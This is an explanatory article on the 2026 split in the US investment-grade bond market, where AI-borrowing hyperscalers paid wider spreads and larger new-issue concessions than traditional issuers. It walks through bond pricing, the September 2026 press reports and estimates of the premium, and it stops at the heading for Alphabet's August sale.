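# The split between AI issuers and traditional borrowers in the investment-grade bond market, September 2026

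## How are investment-grade bonds priced?

In September 2026, investors eagerly bought US investment-grade bonds, the debt of companies that rating agencies judge unlikely to default, from banks, insurers and industrial companies. They were more cautious about companies borrowing to pay for data centres and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Those companies had to offer better terms, Reuters reported in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). The best known of them are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, called hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres. "Better terms" can mean two different things in this market, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how bonds work.

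### Yields, ratings and spreads

A corporate bond is a loan to a company, divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company pays interest at a fixed rate (the coupon) and repays the face value on a set date (the maturity). According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, bondholders receive only interest and principal, however profitable the company becomes, but they rank ahead of shareholders if it goes bankrupt. They therefore gain little when a company's bold investment succeeds and can lose a lot when it fails.

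Investors trade bonds after the first sale, and a bond's price changes while its coupon stays fixed. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at a given price, so it rises when the price falls. The SEC gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 4% coupon. It yields 4% at a price of $1,000, 5.31% at $900 and 2.84% at $1,100.

A company's bond yield is the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, which doesn't depend on the company, plus a spread. The US government borrows by selling Treasury bonds, and investors treat their yield as the return on a loan with practically no risk of default. The spread mostly reflects the credit risk that investors see in the borrower, according to *Issuing International Bonds*, a World Bank guide for governments. The guide's account of pricing also applies to companies. The spread can also include some compensation for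 the risk that the bond will be hard to resell. Traders quote spreads in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

A bond's spread shows how investors judge the borrower's credit, while its coupon also reflects the government's interest rate. On 29 October 2026, Microsoft sold ten-year notes with a coupon of 5.55%, at a spread of 65 basis points, as Atkins reported in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (2026). Roughly 4.9 percentage points of that coupon matched what the government was paying, and the other 0.65 was the extra charge for lending to Microsoft. In January 2017, the company had sold ten-year notes with a lower coupon, 3.3%, but a wider spread, 85 basis points. Between the two sales, Microsoft's interest rate rose by more than two percentage points even though investors charged less for its credit risk.

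Rating agencies supply a separate opinion. Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade borrowers by their ability to repay, and the investment-grade part of the scale has ten steps, from AAA down through AA and A to BBB-. Moody's writes the top step as Aaa and the bottom one as Baa3, the line that Fidelity's *Bond ratings* gives for the start of "high-yield" or "junk" territory. The line matters because many investors work under rules that forbid them to buy below a minimum rating. A lower rating usually brings a wider spread. On 7 September 2026 the average for bonds in the BBB category was 99 basis points, according to FRED's *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026), a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. ("Option-adjusted" means that the calculation allows for a company's right to repay some bonds early.)

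Two companies with the same rating can pay quite different spreads, however, and one company's spread can widen for months while its rating stays the same. The SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* explains that a rating covers only credit risk. It doesn't cover the risk that the bond's market price will fall or that buyers will be scarce, and it doesn't take into account the price at which the bond is offered. AI issuers, for example, have paid more than other borrowers with the same rating.

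Spreads are also wider on longer bonds. Microsoft paid 45 basis points over Treasuries for five years, 65 for ten and 95 for thirty, and the wider market shows the same pattern. In May 2026 the average spread was 69 basis points on bonds with three to five years left (YCharts, *US Corporate 3-5 Year Option-Adjusted Spread*) and 89 on those with seven to ten years left (YCharts, *US Corporate 7-10 Year Option-Adjusted Spread*). Long bonds have wider spreads because the company has more years in which to get into trouble, and because their prices react more strongly to any change in yield. If yields rose by 10 basis points, a holder of Microsoft's new five-year notes would lose about $4 per $1,000 of face value, and a holder of the thirty-year bonds about $13. Market rates also have more time to move against the holder of a long bond, which is the usual explanation for its higher interest,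 but this cannot explain much of the spread because a thirty-year Treasury carries the same risk. Because spreads rise with maturity, a company that sells mostly long bonds will show a wider average spread than an equally sound company that sells short ones.

### Who buys the bonds

Individuals own very few corporate bonds directly. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* recorded $17.2 trillion of corporate and foreign bonds for early 2026, including lower-rated and asset-backed debt. Households held about $0.2 trillion of that. Investors outside the United States held $4.9 trillion, insurers $4.8 trillion, mutual funds $2.6 trillion and pension funds $1.6 trillion. Exchange-traded funds held $1.4 trillion, up from $0.9 trillion at the end of 2023. Insurers and pension funds owe money decades ahead, so long bonds suit them. Many exchange-traded funds and some mutual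 funds track an index.

A bond index is a list of bonds chosen by set rules, with a weight for each. The ICE BofA US Corporate Index, as FRED describes it, includes dollar bonds with an investment-grade average rating, a fixed coupon schedule, more than a year to maturity and at least $250 million outstanding. Each bond's weight is proportional to its outstanding market value, and the index provider revises the list at the end of every month. So a company that borrows more takes up more of the index. A fund that copies the index has to buy the extra bonds. A manager who chooses not to buy them holds a smaller share of that company than the index does, and risks trailing the index if the company's bonds outperform.

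### How a sale runs

Large US companies typically sell their bonds in a single day. *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) tracks 2,955 investment-grade bonds through their sales between late 2019 and the end of 2023, and its averages give a fair picture of an ordinary sale.

In the morning, the underwriters (the banks that run the sale) announce the initial price talk, a first proposal for the spread that they deliberately set high. It averaged 159 basis points. Investors place orders over the next few hours, and these make up the order book. At its peak, the average book was $3.4 billion, or 4.4 times the amount on sale. Bankers call this multiple the cover ratio. Strong demand lets the underwriters cut the spread, or "tighten" it. Some investors then drop out or reduce their orders, and the average book shrank by 18.6%. The final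 spread averaged 134 basis points, 25 below the initial price talk. The banks allocate the bonds and set the final yield by adding the spread to the current Treasury yield. A company can sell several maturities at once, each a tranche with its own spread. Microsoft's $25 billion sale in October had ten tranches.

In the sample of Hotchkiss and colleagues, the new bonds' yields fell by about 2.5 basis points in the first trades, after adjusting for moves in the wider market. That gave buyers an instant gain of roughly $2 million on an average sale. Underwriters like buyers to make a small gain, because a bond that drops at once makes the next sale harder. But buyers do not always get one. Microsoft's new notes traded at spreads 2 to 3 basis points wider the next morning, Atkins noted, after disappointing news from Amazon and Intel.

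Big order books and heavy tightening, which news reports often emphasise, are weaker evidence of demand than they look. Investors expect price guidance to move only towards a lower spread, according to the *Primary Market Handbook* of ICMA, a trade body for the international bond market. Underwriters therefore have good reason to start with a high spread, which leaves them room to cut. The World Bank warns that banks may have priced a heavily oversubscribed sale too generously. Hotchkiss and colleagues found exceptionally high cover ratios at the start of the Covid-19 crisis in 2020, when companies were selling their bonds well below what the market would pay. Their explanation is that underwriters feared withdrawn orders and quick resales, so they offered a higher spread to attract more surplus orders.

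### The new-issue concession

A better yardstick is the price of the company's own older bonds. An investor who wants to lend to Microsoft can always buy one of those from another investor, so a new bond normally has to offer something extra. Mawer's *New issue concessions or lack thereof*, by a Canadian asset manager, puts this down to the absence of any trading history and to the large sums that buyers must commit at once. The extra is the new-issue concession:

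*new-issue concession = spread on the new bond − spread on the same company's existing bonds at the same maturity*

Bankers also call it the "new issue premium," according to GlobalCapital's *This is the end for new issue premiums*. It differs from the spread premium on AI issuers, which is the extra spread on their bonds compared with other companies' investment-grade bonds.

Few companies have an old bond that matures in exactly the right year, so analysts interpolate by drawing a straight line between the nearest shorter and longer bonds. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell $2 billion of ten-year bonds on the same day. Alder is rated A and Birch is rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

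| Invented figures, in basis points | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on existing 7-year bond | 78 | 165 |
| Spread on existing 12-year bond | 98 | 190 |
| Interpolated spread at 10 years | 90 | 180 |
| Initial price talk on new 10-year bond | 130 | 205 |
| Final spread on new 10-year bond | 105 | 180 |
| Tightening during the sale | 25 | 25 |
| **New-issue concession** | **15** | **0** |

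Ten years is three fifths of the way from seven to twelve, so Alder's existing bonds imply a ten-year spread of 78 plus three fifths of 20, or 90 basis points. Its new bond had a spread 15 basis points higher. Birch's existing bonds imply 165 plus three fifths of 25, or 180 basis points, which was the spread on its new bond.

Birch's spread costs it $36 million a year over the Treasury rate, against $21 million for Alder. Yet Birch gave its buyers no concession, because the prices of its old bonds already reflected its weaker credit. Alder borrowed at a narrow spread but still paid a concession of 15 basis points, or $3 million a year, to complete its sale. Both spreads tightened by the same amount, so the tightening doesn't show this difference.

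Actual concessions are often in the single or low double digits of basis points. GlobalCapital's *Issuers that prize spread tightening in primary are barking up the wrong tree* reported an average for corporate issuers of 14.7 basis points in September 2023 and 6.2 in a later count. In 2018, Deutsche Telekom and Volkswagen Bank each paid more than 20 basis points, which Bloomberg News reported that year in *Euro Bond Buyers Reaping Rewards as Companies Pay Up to Sell* as a sign that the market was turning in buyers' favour.

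Concessions are also less exact than a single published number makes them appear. Microsoft's new bond due in 2056 came at 95 basis points, when an older one due in 2057 was trading at 74. Part of that 21-point gap may reflect the older bond's low price rather than a concession. Its coupon is 4.5%, so at that week's yields it cost about 78 cents on the dollar, and investors often accept a slightly lower spread on a bond priced so far below face value. The day of comparison matters even more. By Atkins's account, the old bond's spread had widened by about 15 basis points since the start of October. Measured against its level then, the gap would be about 36 basis points. When old bonds weaken ahead of a sale, the concession measured that day looks smaller, even though the company's cost of borrowing has gone up.

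Press coverage of the AI bond sales often fails to distinguish spreads from concessions. In its September report, Reuters described spreads outside the AI sector as close to historic lows, and a few lines later cited a research note in which the bank BNY found that Alphabet had made a large concession in August. Those spreads are measured against US Treasury yields, whereas Alphabet's concession is the extra yield on its new bonds compared with its existing ones. Like Alder, Alphabet could therefore have made a large concession and still borrowed at a narrower spread than many of the traditional companies whose bonds were in such demand.

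## What did the September 2026 reports find, and on what evidence?

On 22 September 2026 two news organisations, working from separate interviews, described the same division among borrowers. Gertrude Chavez-Dreyfuss wrote for Reuters that the market for highly rated corporate debt had "split in two". In Chief Investment Officer, a trade publication for large investors, Debbie Carlson's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* quoted a fund manager who spoke of "a tale of two markets". The gap had opened before September, however, and nearly all the evidence about particular AI bond sales came from August or earlier.

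### The reports and where their information came from

Reuters provided the direct price comparison, giving an average spread of about 115 basis points for AI issuers and 78 for the wider investment-grade market. It also contrasted two recent bond sales and interviewed fund managers, who said they were wary of AI issuers because of the amount of borrowing and the difficulty of predicting it. In response, investors were demanding larger concessions and rethinking their concentration limits, the caps on how much of a portfolio they may hold in one company's debt.

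KSL in Utah and BNN Bloomberg in Canada ran the Reuters text. The Swedish business site Realtid published its own article that evening, Stenlund's (2026) *Investerare har börjat kräva rabatt på AI-obligationer* ("Investors have begun to demand a discount on AI bonds"). It credits Reuters, repeats its figures and has no original interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the report. Its photo caption mentions OpenAI, but the AI issuers Reuters discussed by name were Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

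Carlson's article is a better check because it draws on different people and research. John Queen of Capital Group told Carlson that hyperscalers' spreads were wide while most other investment-grade spreads remained unusually narrow. Queen also doubted that wider spreads would slow the borrowing much. A company that expects to earn 30% to 50% on its AI investments may not care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points. If so, it will keep selling bonds, and buyers who wait may get better terms.

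Spending on AI also brings business to banks, utilities and industrial companies, and Matt Brill of Invesco said nobody really knew how creditworthy those companies would look without it. Investors who buy their bonds to avoid AI may therefore be less protected from an AI slump than they think.

Two days later, Chief Investment Officer also published *By the Numbers*, a set of charts by Amy Resnick. The five hyperscalers sold $20.1 billion of bonds in 2024, $93.3 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Their share of US investment-grade supply rose from 2% to 6% and then 11%. The charts cover borrowing and capital spending but not spreads, concessions or orders, so they do not show what investors charged to lend.

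The figures in those charts and the issuance totals in Carlson's article come from research that the fund manager Vanguard published on 19 August (Baynes, 2026). The data run to 31 July, so the totals leave out Alphabet's August sale. Baynes judged that, with spreads close to historic lows, investors were earning little for the growing concentration in AI debt. He recommended watching concessions and order books on large AI sales for signs of change.

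### Who spoke to the reporters

| Person | Position | Interviewed by | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colby Stilson | Head of fixed income, Brown Advisory, London | Reuters | Brown Advisory is very selective about hyperscaler debt because more is coming and returns on the investment are hard to see |
| Loren Moran | Fixed income portfolio manager, Wellington Management | Reuters | Investors have cash but many prefer to use it outside AI |
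| Lon Erickson | Portfolio manager, Thornburg Investment Management | Reuters | Meta and Alphabet bonds trade at wider spreads than those of similarly rated companies |
| Russell Brownback | Deputy chief investment officer for global fixed income, BlackRock | Reuters | Supply and demand explain the wider spreads |
| Nick Elfner | Co-head of research, Breckinridge Capital Advisors | Reuters | Surprise bond sales soon after earlier ones damage confidence |
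| John Queen | Fixed-income portfolio manager, Capital Group | Chief Investment Officer | Hyperscalers' spreads will probably stay wide for a while |
| Matt Brill | Head of North America investment grade credit, Invesco | Chief Investment Officer | The supply is "too much of a good thing" |

All seven work for firms that buy bonds on behalf of clients. These firms do better on a new bond when its spread is wider, so their managers have a reason to complain about supply and to predict that buyers who wait will get better prices. Erickson told Reuters that many investors were holding money back to buy hyperscaler debt later if spreads widened further.

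Their interests are mixed, though, because funds that already own AI issuers' bonds lose money on them when spreads widen. BlackRock has also been on the borrowing side, raising $12.5 billion for a Meta data-centre project. It had to pay a larger concession to attract long-term investors, according to an August article by 李 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg's reporting (*AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*).

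The buyers' financial stake is a good reason to discount their forecasts and their opinions about fair spreads. It is a weaker reason to doubt what they said about their own buying, because demand in this market is the sum of such decisions. It is no reason to doubt the spreads that Goldman Sachs and the index provider ICE recorded.

The evidence is also stronger because someone with the opposite incentive described the same problem. John Servidea co-heads investment-grade finance at JPMorgan, which earns fees by selling these bonds. 李 reported that Servidea said weak trading in recently sold bonds was the biggest obstacle for banks and borrowers. He thought that the market could absorb the bonds eventually, but that their size and pace had caused "indigestion".

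Seven people are a small sample, and the reporters chose them. All seven work for asset managers. An insurer that needs thirty-year bonds to match its obligations might have answered differently.

### Market data, single deals and opinion

The average spreads are the strongest evidence in the reports because they cover many bonds and reflect actual prices. But the figure for AI issuers comes from Goldman Sachs and the figure for the wider market comes from ICE BofA, so the difference between them depends partly on how each firm chose its bonds.

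Other statistics in the reports are weaker evidence of the split. Reuters cited Goldman's forecast that hyperscalers' gross borrowing would rise 60% in 2027, to $420 billion. It compared this with a 30% rise in all US corporate bond issuance, to $1.9 trillion, in the first eight months of 2026. The forecast and the issuance figure cover different periods, and both measure the quantity of bonds rather than their price.

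The gap in spreads existed before September. On 5 August, strategists at J.P. Morgan's asset management arm noted that technology companies' spreads were wider than the investment-grade average. Jackson and Liu (2026) pointed out in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* that this reversed a long-standing advantage for the sector. In a report carried by CTV News the same month, Neil Sutherland of the fund manager Schroders also spoke of "indigestion", particularly in technology spreads. The September articles added a clearer contrast with traditional borrowers, who were selling bonds easily while the AI issuers paid more.

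The evidence for a contrast between individual sales is weaker. Reuters compared Alphabet, which had to offer a large concession in August, with the insurance broker Aon, which attracted $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion sale in September. This compares price with orders, and a large order book can partly reflect a generous opening offer. Moran made a more useful comparison, saying that recent drug-company and insurance financings had needed little or no concession, but gave no figures.

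The sales also took place in different months. Large AI issuers stayed out of the market in September, so the reporters had no AI sale from the same weeks to compare with Aon's. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers* described the August market as thin and half-staffed, which may have raised borrowing costs for any issuer that month.

Alphabet's concession was still unusually large. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* put it above 20 basis points on the long bonds, while TwentyFour Asset Management put the usual range for most of 2026 at 4 to 8. A quiet August seems unlikely to explain all of the difference, especially as BNY found a similar concession on Amazon's bonds in early July.

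Elfner also claimed more broadly that some AI bond sales had drawn less demand than investors expected from such prominent companies, and that a number of the bonds had traded poorly afterwards. Elfner named no examples, but figures from the summer support both claims. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that orders for hyperscalers' bonds had fallen from nearly five times the amount on sale in February to less than twice in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point. Cover ratios are only a rough guide to demand, but orders shrank even as concessions grew, which suggests that demand had weakened.

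李 gives figures on how two large deals from June and July traded after the sales. The spread on Amazon's new ten-year bonds widened by as much as 7 basis points within days, and the spread on Nvidia's widened by about 5 in the first week. Normally, spreads on about two thirds of new US investment-grade bonds narrow in the first few days.

Brownback told Reuters that some AI issuers rated AA were paying spreads closer to those of BBB companies. Queen told Chief Investment Officer that some AI issuers' bonds rated AA or A traded at BBB levels, or even at BB, which is below investment grade.

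Neither remark included a maturity, which matters because spreads rise with maturity and hyperscalers sell many twenty- and thirty-year bonds. Microsoft's thirty-year spread in October was close to the September average for BBB bonds of all maturities, but this alone doesn't mean that investors treated Microsoft as a BBB company. Brownback and Queen would need to compare bonds of the same maturity to show that.

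The explanations for the wider spreads are mostly opinion, but some have facts behind them. Fund managers complained that they could not tell when the next large sale would come. 李 reported that banks had started leaving very large technology deals out of their weekly forecasts of new bond sales to avoid revealing a client's plans. In October, credit strategists also described AI borrowing as poorly signalled in advance, according to *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026).

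### Did investors fear default or refuse to buy?

Although the market was described as "split in two", the reporters found that investors were still lending to the AI companies and did not expect them to fail. Portfolio managers told Reuters that they were not worried about hyperscalers defaulting, and Erickson noted that Meta and Alphabet produce plenty of cash. Baynes considered the five companies exceptionally strong borrowers, with debts that most industrial companies would envy.

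There was some disagreement about smaller changes in credit quality. Chief Investment Officer cited Slok's observation that credit-default swaps had become more expensive for hyperscalers but not for banks. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price rises when investors see more credit risk. Slok concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' finances. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thought such worries might be overblown, because much of the borrowing was by companies with low debts and rising earnings. Slok could be right even if default remained unlikely.

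Investors were still willing to lend to the AI issuers, though they asked for a concession, and Alphabet completed its August sale. Demand for investment-grade bonds as a whole was also healthy. *Hyperscaler credit*, an August research note from BNY, reported that insurers had added $18 billion to their holdings in 2026 and asset managers $12 billion, while foreign holdings had fallen by just over $1 billion. BNY saw no immediate cause for alarm but warned that investors might become too concentrated in the same issuers.

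Concentration limits are the only reason the reports give for investors to stop buying altogether. Moran told Reuters that some institutions were nearing their limits for individual technology companies. The institutions had to count the companies' own bonds together with the debt of separate data-centre ventures they backed. An investor who reaches such a limit can't buy more at any spread without first selling something or changing the rule.

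## How large was the spread premium?

The averages that Reuters reported, about 115 basis points for AI issuers and 78 for the whole investment-grade market, imply a spread premium of 37. A company that sells $25 billion of bonds at the AI average therefore pays $92.5 million a year more than it would at the market average:

*$25 billion × 0.37% = $92.5 million a year*

The premium of 37 basis points is small next to what the five hyperscalers spend. They sold $132 billion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, and 37 basis points on that amount comes to $488 million a year. The US asset manager Neuberger Berman expects their capital spending to reach about $700 billion in 2026 (*How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit*, 2026), so the yearly premium equals about 0.07% of that spending.

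A company pays the premium only on bonds it sells after spreads have widened, because its older bonds have fixed coupons. New-issue concessions are a separate cost. They averaged about 18 basis points on AI issuers' bond sales in early November and under 7 on others, according to Goldman Sachs figures that 李 reported.

### Why the two averages are not like for like

Ideally, the premium would measure how much more investors charge an AI issuer than an otherwise similar traditional borrower. The gap of 37 basis points only approximates this, because the two averages come from different firms, the market average includes AI issuers, and the two sets of bonds differ in rating and maturity.

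The measured premium depends heavily on which companies count as AI issuers. Reuters took its figure of 115 from Goldman but did not list the companies it covered. Goldman's *Gaining an Active Edge in Investment Grade Credit* (Farquhar and Wang, 2026) defines AI-related issuers as the members of the bank's "GS TMT AI Basket", again without a list. Goldman also follows an "AI leader basket". Zach Ablon, who runs its credit sales desk, said in Goldman Sachs' *How AI Debt Is Reshaping the Credit Market* (2026) that this basket's spread had nearly doubled within twelve months from a low of 74 basis points.

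Ablon's "nearly twice" would put the AI spread close to 148 basis points, well above the 115 Reuters reported. Either the two figures cover different companies, or spreads narrowed between Ablon's remarks, made around the middle of the year, and late September. The second explanation is plausible, because Jeffrey Papai, a credit sales trader at Goldman, wrote in October that spreads on the bank's AI basket usually widened when a wave of bond sales began and narrowed in quiet months such as May and September, Li reported. If so, Reuters' figure reflects the premium during a quiet period.

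The premium was much smaller across the technology sector as a whole. On 17 July 2026, the sector's investment-grade bonds had an average spread of 83 basis points, compared with 76 for the whole index, a premium of 7 basis points, according to *AI Weekly* (2026) from the Japanese bank MUFG. But the sector includes many companies that are not borrowing to build data centres, so this figure understates the premium that Reuters described.

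The market's average spread depends little on the choice of index or the exact date. The spread on Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade bonds was also 78 basis points on 1 September, according to a Bloomberg News analysis carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Papai found that the market's average spread widened by just 1 basis point between mid-August and mid-October.

The index's average spread of 78 basis points includes AI issuers' own bonds, which raise it. Papai put the weight of nine AI-linked companies at just over 6% of the index. If their bonds averaged 115 basis points, the other 94% must have averaged about 75.6. The gap between AI issuers and everyone else would then be about 39 basis points, 2 more than the headline figure.

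Correcting for ratings also raises the premium, and by more. S&P rates Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft AA- or better, according to MUFG, while the average for the ICE BofA index is A-. State Street's *AI Is Becoming a Credit Cycle Story* says the hyperscalers' borrowing is improving the credit quality of the investment-grade index. Companies with such ratings normally pay a smaller spread than the market average, so 78 basis points is too high a benchmark for them. Oracle is an exception, because S&P cut its rating to BBB- on 9 July.

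BBB bonds had an average spread of 99 basis points in early September, which allows a rough estimate of how ratings affect the premium. If BBB bonds made up half of the index, the other half, rated A- or higher, would have averaged 57. If every AI issuer were rated A- or higher, the premium over companies with similar ratings would be 58 basis points instead of 37. If a quarter of the AI bonds had BBB ratings, as Oracle's do, the right benchmark would be 67.5 and the premium 47.5.

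Maturity has the opposite effect. More than half of the money that hyperscalers raised in very large dollar bond sales in 2026 came from bonds maturing in 10 to 50 years, according to MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026). Ablon said AI companies and those financing AI accounted for 40% of the year's new investment-grade bonds of 15 years or longer. Because spreads rise with maturity, the average spread on AI bonds would exceed the market average even if investors thought AI issuers and traditional borrowers equally sound.

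The AI bonds are longer than the index as a whole, as their index weights show. Papai put the nine companies' weight at just over 6% by market value and nearly 8% by duration. Duration measures how strongly a bond's price reacts to a change in yield, and it is higher for long bonds. The ratio of the second weight to the first is about 1.3, so the nine companies' bonds are roughly 30% more sensitive to yields than the index. According to Ablon, Amazon now has the largest duration weight of any company in the index, up from twentieth a year earlier.

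Microsoft's October spreads, 45 basis points for five years and 95 for thirty, give an idea of how much maturity affects spreads. A portfolio split equally between those two bonds would have an average spread of 70 basis points, while one with only a quarter in the thirty-year bond would average 57.5. The first portfolio's spread is 12.5 basis points wider, although the borrower and the day are the same. It is also about a third more sensitive to yields than the second, which is close to the actual difference between AI bonds and the index.

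Subtracting about 12 basis points for maturity, then adding 2 for the overlap and 10 to 21 for ratings, would leave a premium of roughly 37 to 48 basis points. This estimate is crude because it relies on assumed shares of BBB bonds and uses Microsoft's spreads to represent those of a typical company, which might pay relatively more to borrow for thirty years. Still, the corrections largely offset each other, so the headline gap is probably about the right size.

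### A check from within one index

Papai's October note also contains a calculation that avoids two of these problems by using a single index and separating the AI issuers from the rest. Papai removed Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Super Micro from the investment-grade index. The spread of the remaining bonds was 2 to 2.5 basis points narrower than that of the full index.

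That looks tiny, but the nine companies make up only a small part of the index. Let *w* be their weight, *A* their average spread and *R* the average spread of all the other bonds. The spread of the full index, *I*, is the weighted average of the two groups:

*I = wA + (1 − w)R*

Subtracting *R* from both sides gives *I − R = w(A − R)*. The left side is the change that Papai measured, and *A − R* is the premium, so:

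*premium = change in the index's spread ÷ weight of the companies removed*

With a weight of 6%, a change of 2 basis points implies a premium of 33 basis points, and a change of 2.5 implies a premium of 42. The gap of 39 basis points between AI issuers and everyone else, calculated above from the Reuters figures, falls inside that range.

The formula holds only if the index's spread is an average weighted by market value. Some analysts also weight spreads by duration, which gives long bonds more influence. If Papai did so, the divisor would be nearly 8%, and the premium would be about 25 to 31 basis points. The weight of "just over 6%" is also approximate. If it were 6.4%, for example, the premium would be 31 to 39 basis points.

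Other sources give similar weights. Bloomberg put six hyperscalers at about 5% of its US index, double their share two years earlier. *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (Karoui, 2026), a study for the fund manager PIMCO, puts the hyperscalers at 4.8% in early August. Papai's group has a larger weight because it includes chip companies.

Some AI borrowing is still counted among the "other" bonds or falls outside the index. Papai's list leaves out SpaceX, which sold $25 billion of bonds in June, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. Many data-centre projects raise money through bonds that only large institutions may buy, which the main Bloomberg corporate index excludes, according to Jackson and Liu. The calculation therefore measures the premium on nine large companies, and the premium on riskier AI projects could be quite different.

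Papai's result is also not fully independent of the Reuters comparison, because Goldman supplied the AI figures for both. Karoui found, using Bloomberg's index, that US investment-grade bonds had generally performed better in 2026 without the hyperscalers than with them. This gives some outside support for the direction of Papai's result, but not for its size.

李's account of the note gives September 2025 as the start of the pause in AI bond sales, but the correct date must be September 2026. The same article reports 23 AI-related sales of at least $3 billion since September 2025, worth $378 billion in all, which would be impossible if the pause had begun then. The mistake doesn't affect the index calculation.

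### Comparisons by rating and maturity

Papai's method still compares long bonds from highly rated companies with a market of lower-rated, shorter bonds. A better test would compare each AI bond with others of the same rating and maturity.

Bloomberg's September analysis comes closest to measuring the premium. Bloomberg found about $580 billion of non-financial bonds in the United States that had more than three years left and unusually wide spreads for their rating. In late August, bonds from 25 US companies with single-A ratings had wider spreads than the BBB curve, which shows the typical BBB spread at each maturity. Because the curve takes maturity into account, this makes it more plausible that some AI issuers pay BBB spreads, as fund managers told reporters in September.

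However, the 25 companies came from five sectors, and AI borrowing was only one of the causes Bloomberg identified. Carmakers were paying more because of Chinese competition, software companies because AI threatened their products, and insurers because of their exposure to private credit. The $580 billion therefore does not measure the AI premium.

Janus Henderson's *Après moi, le déluge* (2026) compares the spreads of BBB-rated technology and industrial companies. Technology spreads widened relative to industrial ones in the year to June 2026. A difference in rating category cannot explain the change, since both groups were rated BBB. But the comparison includes only Oracle among the largest AI borrowers, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have much higher ratings.

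Karoui instead compared Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds with the same companies' euro bonds of similar duration. The dollar bonds did worse between March and early August. A company's ability to repay is much the same in either currency, so at least part of the extra spread on its dollar bonds must come from conditions in the dollar market. This comparison cannot measure the full premium because investors may have charged AI issuers extra in euros too.

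None of these studies produces a single premium for AI issuers matched on both rating and maturity, but they make it unlikely that the premium results only from how Goldman and ICE chose their bonds.

### From a discount to a premium

A year earlier, the hyperscalers' bonds had a spread about 24 basis points below the market average, as their high ratings would suggest. In September 2025 a Bank of America basket of their bonds had a spread of 50 basis points, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). The ICE BofA index fell to 74 basis points that month, its narrowest in 15 years, according to Janus Henderson's *Mega issuance and the AI arms race*.

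Papai's figures show the same reversal. In October 2025, the nine companies made up just under 4% of the index, and removing them would have raised its spread by about 0.5 basis points. Dividing −0.5 by 4% gives a premium of about −13, so investors charged the AI companies roughly 13 basis points less than the rest. Because the change was so small, rounding makes the size of this discount uncertain, though its sign is reliable. If the true change was anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 basis points, the discount was between 6 and 19 basis points.

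It is harder to say when the discount became a premium. The spread on Bank of America's basket had reached 78 basis points by 11 November 2025. Farquhar and Wang found that hyperscalers' spreads ended the year 20 basis points above their lowest level. If that low was close to the 50 basis points in Bank of America's data, hyperscalers' spreads ended the year at about 70 basis points, no wider than the market's spread had been in September.

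Yet early in 2026 the fund manager Schroders estimated that hyperscalers' spreads were more than 25 basis points above the market's, the largest gap in ten years, according to The DESK's *Spreads show investors absorbing giant issuance but balk at hyperscalers* (2026). These estimates are hard to reconcile unless they cover different bonds. But if Schroders was right, about two thirds of the gap that Reuters reported in September had existed since the start of the year.

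| Date | AI group | Compared with | Premium, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hyperscaler basket, 50 (The Irish Times) | ICE BofA index, 74 (Janus Henderson) | −24 |
| October 2025 | Papai's nine companies (李) | Rest of the index | about −13 |
| Early 2026 | Hyperscalers (The DESK) | US investment-grade market | more than 25 |
| July 2026 | Technology sector, 83 (MUFG) | Whole index, 76 | 7 |
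| September 2026 | Goldman's AI issuers, 115 (Reuters) | ICE BofA index, 78 | 37 |
| October 2026 | Papai's nine companies (李) | Rest of the index | 33 to 42 |

The two rows from Papai's note are the best guide to the change because they cover the same companies and were calculated with the same method. They imply that AI issuers' spreads rose 46 to 55 basis points in a year relative to other companies' spreads.

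The longer maturities of the AI companies' bonds cannot explain much of that rise. In October 2025 the nine companies made up just under 4% of the index by market value and just under 5% by duration, so their bonds were already about 25% more sensitive to yields than the index. A year later they were about 30% more sensitive. That gap grew only slightly while the premium went from negative to positive, so investors must have been demanding higher spreads on similar bonds. Analysts made the same point about Amazon, according to an August report by CTV News. They estimated that the spread on its latest long-dated bonds, about 120 basis points, was roughly double what it would have been a year before.

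Early in this shift, Goldman concluded that investors in investment-grade bonds were worried about particular issuers and not about the AI sector as a whole, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI credit concerns playing out differently in investment grade and high yield* (2025). By early December 2025, AI-related sectors had done 70 basis points worse than non-financial bonds in general that year, but 15 basis points better when the companies borrowing directly for AI were excluded.

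## Which AI issuers paid more, and how much?

Among the AI issuers that sold dollar bonds in the summer of 2026, SpaceX paid the widest known spreads, 140 basis points on ten-year bonds and about 175 on thirty-year ones. Alphabet and Amazon have much higher ratings and borrowed more cheaply, but each gave buyers a concession of roughly 20 basis points on its long bonds. Nvidia gave about 5. Each of the four raised $25 billion, so the size of the sale can't explain the differences.

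### Alphabet's sale of 6 August

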